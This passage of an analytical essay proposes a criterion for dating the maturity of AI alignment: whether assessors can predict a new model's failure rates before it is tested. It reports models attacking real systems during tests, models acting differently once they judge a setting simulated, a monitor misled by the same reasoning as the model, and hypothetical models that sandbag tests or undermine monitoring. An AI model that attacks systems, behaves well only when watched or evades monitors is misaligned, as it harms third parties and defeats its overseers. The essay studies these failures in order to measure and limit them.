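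Simulated disasters are the obvious substitute, but their results depend heavily on how people build them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found six runs in which it had attacked real systems, about 1 in 24,000. Anthropic later recreated the worst of these incidents in a simulation. The model responsible took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

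Both kinds of figure are correct, but neither alone is the model's failure rate. The low one averages over thousands of tests that gave the model no incentive to attack, while the high one comes from a situation chosen because the model had already failed in it. At a rate of 1 attack in 24,000 tests, someone who ran 1,000 ordinary tests before release would have had a 96% chance of seeing none. Someone who knew which situation to build could have found the problem in an afternoon, but nobody had thought of it.

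Models can also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the results may exaggerate the danger in real use. But the incident that the simulations reproduced also began with a model calling its surroundings a simulation, when it was in fact on the real internet, so the results may reflect a real danger. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from them, and I don't see how a larger simulation would settle whether they apply to real use.

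Aircraft certifiers estimate the rates of failures too rare to measure directly by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, but AI safeguards may not be independent. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000 and a monitor misses 1 case in 100. If the two are independent, undetected misbehaviour occurs in 1 task in 100,000. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on its most serious incident, the monitor missed it because it accepted the model's reasoning and also concluded that the environment was simulated. If arguments that mislead the model usually mislead the monitor as well, the rate of undetected misbehaviour stays close to 1 in 1,000.

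### Predicting the next model's failures

One criterion for maturity is whether independent assessors can predict how often a new and more capable model will fail in specified ways, publishing their predictions before anyone tests it. If their predictions hold over several generations of models, the field understands its subject well enough to predict some things about systems that don't exist yet. This criterion is similar to Worrall's idea that a mature science predicts phenomena that nobody built into it.

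A forecaster could date the maturity of alignment to the first year when, for five successive generations, the measured rate of every listed failure has been between half and double the rate assessors predicted.

Five generations are enough to make luck unlikely. If an assessor with no insight landed in that range half the time, the probability of doing so five times in a row would be 1/32, or about 3%. Assessing more kinds of failure wouldn't help as much, because a model that is more deceptive than expected will probably also be worse than expected in several related ways.

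Predicting that the next model will behave like the last one is currently not accurate enough. The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (2026) reports simulated attack rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so using the older model's rate as the prediction would have been too low by a factor of 4.6. For Anthropic's simulated incident, using the older model's 80% would have been too high by a factor of 2.7. Because the errors go in both directions, a simple correction would not fix them.

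An unexpected improvement should also count as a failed prediction. Anthropic found that biased reasoning, one of the flaws behind its incidents, had become rarer in its newer models, but it found no single root cause and had only a hypothesis for the improvement. A developer that doesn't know why a failure became rarer can't count on it staying rare.

The closest attempt to meet this criterion is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's deployment on the company's own coding work. The simulation needs a finished model, so it predicts a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. But the criterion requires predicting the next generation's behaviour from the current one, before the next one is tested.

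#### The data it needs

Assessors would need failure rates for several past models on the same kinds of task, and a capability measure that shows how far ahead the new model is. They would also want the training data and results from smaller training runs, such as those OpenAI carried out in August. Testers would need tasks that neither the developer nor the model had seen.

Measuring rare failures also takes many runs. If 20 failures are expected, chance will usually produce between 11 and 29, which is within the range of half to double that number. The table shows how many runs are needed to expect 20 failures, and the computing time if each run takes ten hours, the low end for Anthropic's incidents.

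| Predicted failure rate | Runs needed | Agent time at ten hours a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 400 | About 6 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 23 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 million | About 2,300 years |

Agents can work in parallel, so a thousand copies would finish the work in the middle row in just over a week. The bottom row would take them more than two years, by which time the model would be obsolete. This limits how rare a failure the criterion can cover in practice.

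#### Who could run it

The forecasters and the testers should be different people, and neither group should work for the developer. METR or Apollo could forecast, and a government institute could hold the sealed tasks and run them. Rival companies could also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, but only with models they had already released.

Existing agreements are limited more by their length than by the access they give. Apollo's team has four months at OpenAI and Transluce has six weeks, but a record covering five generations would take years. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the record would have to include. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its incidents looks like a better starting point, since it runs for eight weeks with an option to extend and lets employees share confidential information.

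One advantage of forecasting over judging a safety case is that test results expose an overly favorable prediction as soon as testing ends. An assessor who accepts a weak safety case to please the developer may never be shown to be wrong.

#### How people could game it

- Forecasters could choose only failures that hardly change between models. Testers should set the list, and it should include a forecast of how many serious failures will turn up that aren't on it. OpenAI's July failures would have counted there, since its tests before deployment had not captured them.
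- Developers could train against the listed failures until the numbers came out right. The August study shows how easily this could happen, because agents that optimised a single benchmark produced no improvement that carried over to others. Fresh tasks help, as does comparing the results with a random sample of real use.
- Developers could withhold a model that broke the predictions. Leaving out GPT-6.1 Astra because nobody released it would be survivorship bias, so the rule must cover every model that reaches testing.
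- Developers could divide one large advance into many small ones, each easy to predict. A minimum gap of, say, five points on the Epoch index would prevent this. At about 15 points a year, five such steps would take at least 20 months.
- A model could recognise the tests and behave well only during them. No rule about forecasting solves this, which is why the comparison with real use matters most.

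Predicting a model's behavior accurately doesn't make the model safe. Assessors could meet this criterion by correctly forecasting that a model would take harmful actions in 30% of cases, but nobody should release that model. Developers would still need to set a maximum rate of harmful actions for each use in advance, based on what its users can tolerate.

#### Which past fields it could date

Aviation comes closest to meeting the criterion, but even it would have trouble. A prediction that the Boeing 737 MAX would crash about as often as its predecessor would have been off by more than the criterion allows, and so would Hayes's forecast for air travel as a whole. Crashes are so rare that a few can change the rate a lot, so a fair rule would allow a wider range for rarer failures.

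Nuclear engineers made a prediction of the right kind in 1975, when a US government study estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, before American power reactors had run for 1,000 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been under 5%. The study had identified small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island as an important route to a meltdown, so its account of the mechanism was better than its estimate of the frequency.

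Medicine would fail a maturity criterion that required researchers to predict which drugs will succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved, and researchers can't tell in advance which ones will be. Patients can still depend on approved drugs because regulators require each one to be tested before doctors prescribe it.

The best argument that the criterion is too demanding is the comparison with medicine. If medicine can be dependable without predicting its next drug, alignment could be dependable without predicting its next model, as long as developers test every model thoroughly before they use it. The analogy fails where the testing itself is dangerous. A drug that proves harmful in a trial injures a few volunteers and the harm doesn't spread, whereas several of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical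 model whose developers can't rule out that it could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities or undermine monitoring. Developers of a model like that can't safely wait for the test results, so they need some ability to predict how it will behave. For a less capable model, thorough testing before use is probably enough.

The criterion therefore passes four of the tests but does badly on past fields. It could date few of them, and the ones that come closest have patchy records. A forecaster who adopts it gets a more relevant criterion but loses most of the historical data needed to estimate a base rate.

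### Whether a single date misleads

Many researchers would object to dating the field's maturity at all, because maturity is a matter of degree. Alignment researchers may be able to predict sycophancy in a chatbot years before they can predict how an agent will behave on a week-long task. A single date hides that difference. It also implies a sudden change, when in practice understanding accumulates and is sometimes lost.

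The objection is correct. US airlines, for example, passed different safety thresholds decades apart. But a scale without dates would be worse. If alignment is always "partly mature", no forecast of its maturity can be wrong, and a company can cite whichever part suits it. Developers also face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model.

One way out is to give each decision its own threshold and its own date.

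| Decision | What assessors would have to predict correctly |
|---|---|
| Release a chatbot without tools | Common failures, of about 1 in 100 conversations |
| Let agents work for days inside a company's systems | Unauthorised actions, of about 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Let a model do most of the work of training its successor | Rare attempts to undermine oversight, including ones that earlier models never made |

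The rates are illustrative, and real ones would depend on how much harm each failure could do. Alignment might be close to the top row now. Assessors can't confirm the bottom row by testing alone, because nobody can run enough trials of a rare failure in a model that might be hiding it. They would also need an explanation of why the failure occurs.

Each date also needs a rule for when to withdraw it, as NASA has for its technology readiness levels. Each new model is a redesigned system, so its developer should have to earn the rating again.
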